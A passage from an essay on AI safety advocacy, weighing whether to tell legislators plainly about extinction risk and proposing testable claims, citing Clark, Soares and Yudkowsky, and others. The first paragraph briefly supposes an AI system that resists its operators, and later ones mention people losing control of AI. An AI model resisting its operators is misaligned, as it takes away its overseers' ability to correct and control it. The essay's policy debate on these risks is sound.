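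Clark praised the institute for stating its position clearly, though his own policy views were far less certain. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also argue that policy has to rest on the real situation and not on messages that seem safe. This matters practically as well as morally, because a legislature that has heard only about biological weapons will write a law about them, and that law may do nothing about an AI system that resists its operators.

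Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, asks readers to imagine a senior official who has spent the morning thinking about a war, inflation and terrorist plots when a worried young person with a doctorate announces that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone. The official would have to take staff off other problems just to learn about the subject, and would find that the experts contradict one another. An official who did act would get little credit for preventing a catastrophe that most people had never heard of.

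Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that present concerns may get existential risk onto the agenda. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people worry about what they feel now, which "doesn’t mean that they don’t believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. That is a good reason to build a coalition with people who have other worries, but it does not require anyone to present those worries as their own main reason for supporting regulation.

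Claims about distant systems also give listeners less to check. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their own AI work will destroy the world, complain that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence. Trials with today's models can't refute the claim in its title, so they can't provide convincing support for it either. The size of the feared loss makes this worse, because if the harm is human extinction, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any precaution. Clark worried in 2024 that people who think extinction very likely would feel entitled to do anything to prevent it.

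The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because advocates can give their real reason and also make claims that people can check. Even the worried forecasters in the 2023 project with sceptics named a test result that would make them less worried. An advocate could tell a legislator, "I want this law because I think people may lose control of AI, and these are the abilities I expect testers to find first." If testers found none of them by 2030, the advocate would have to explain to the legislator why the law was still needed.
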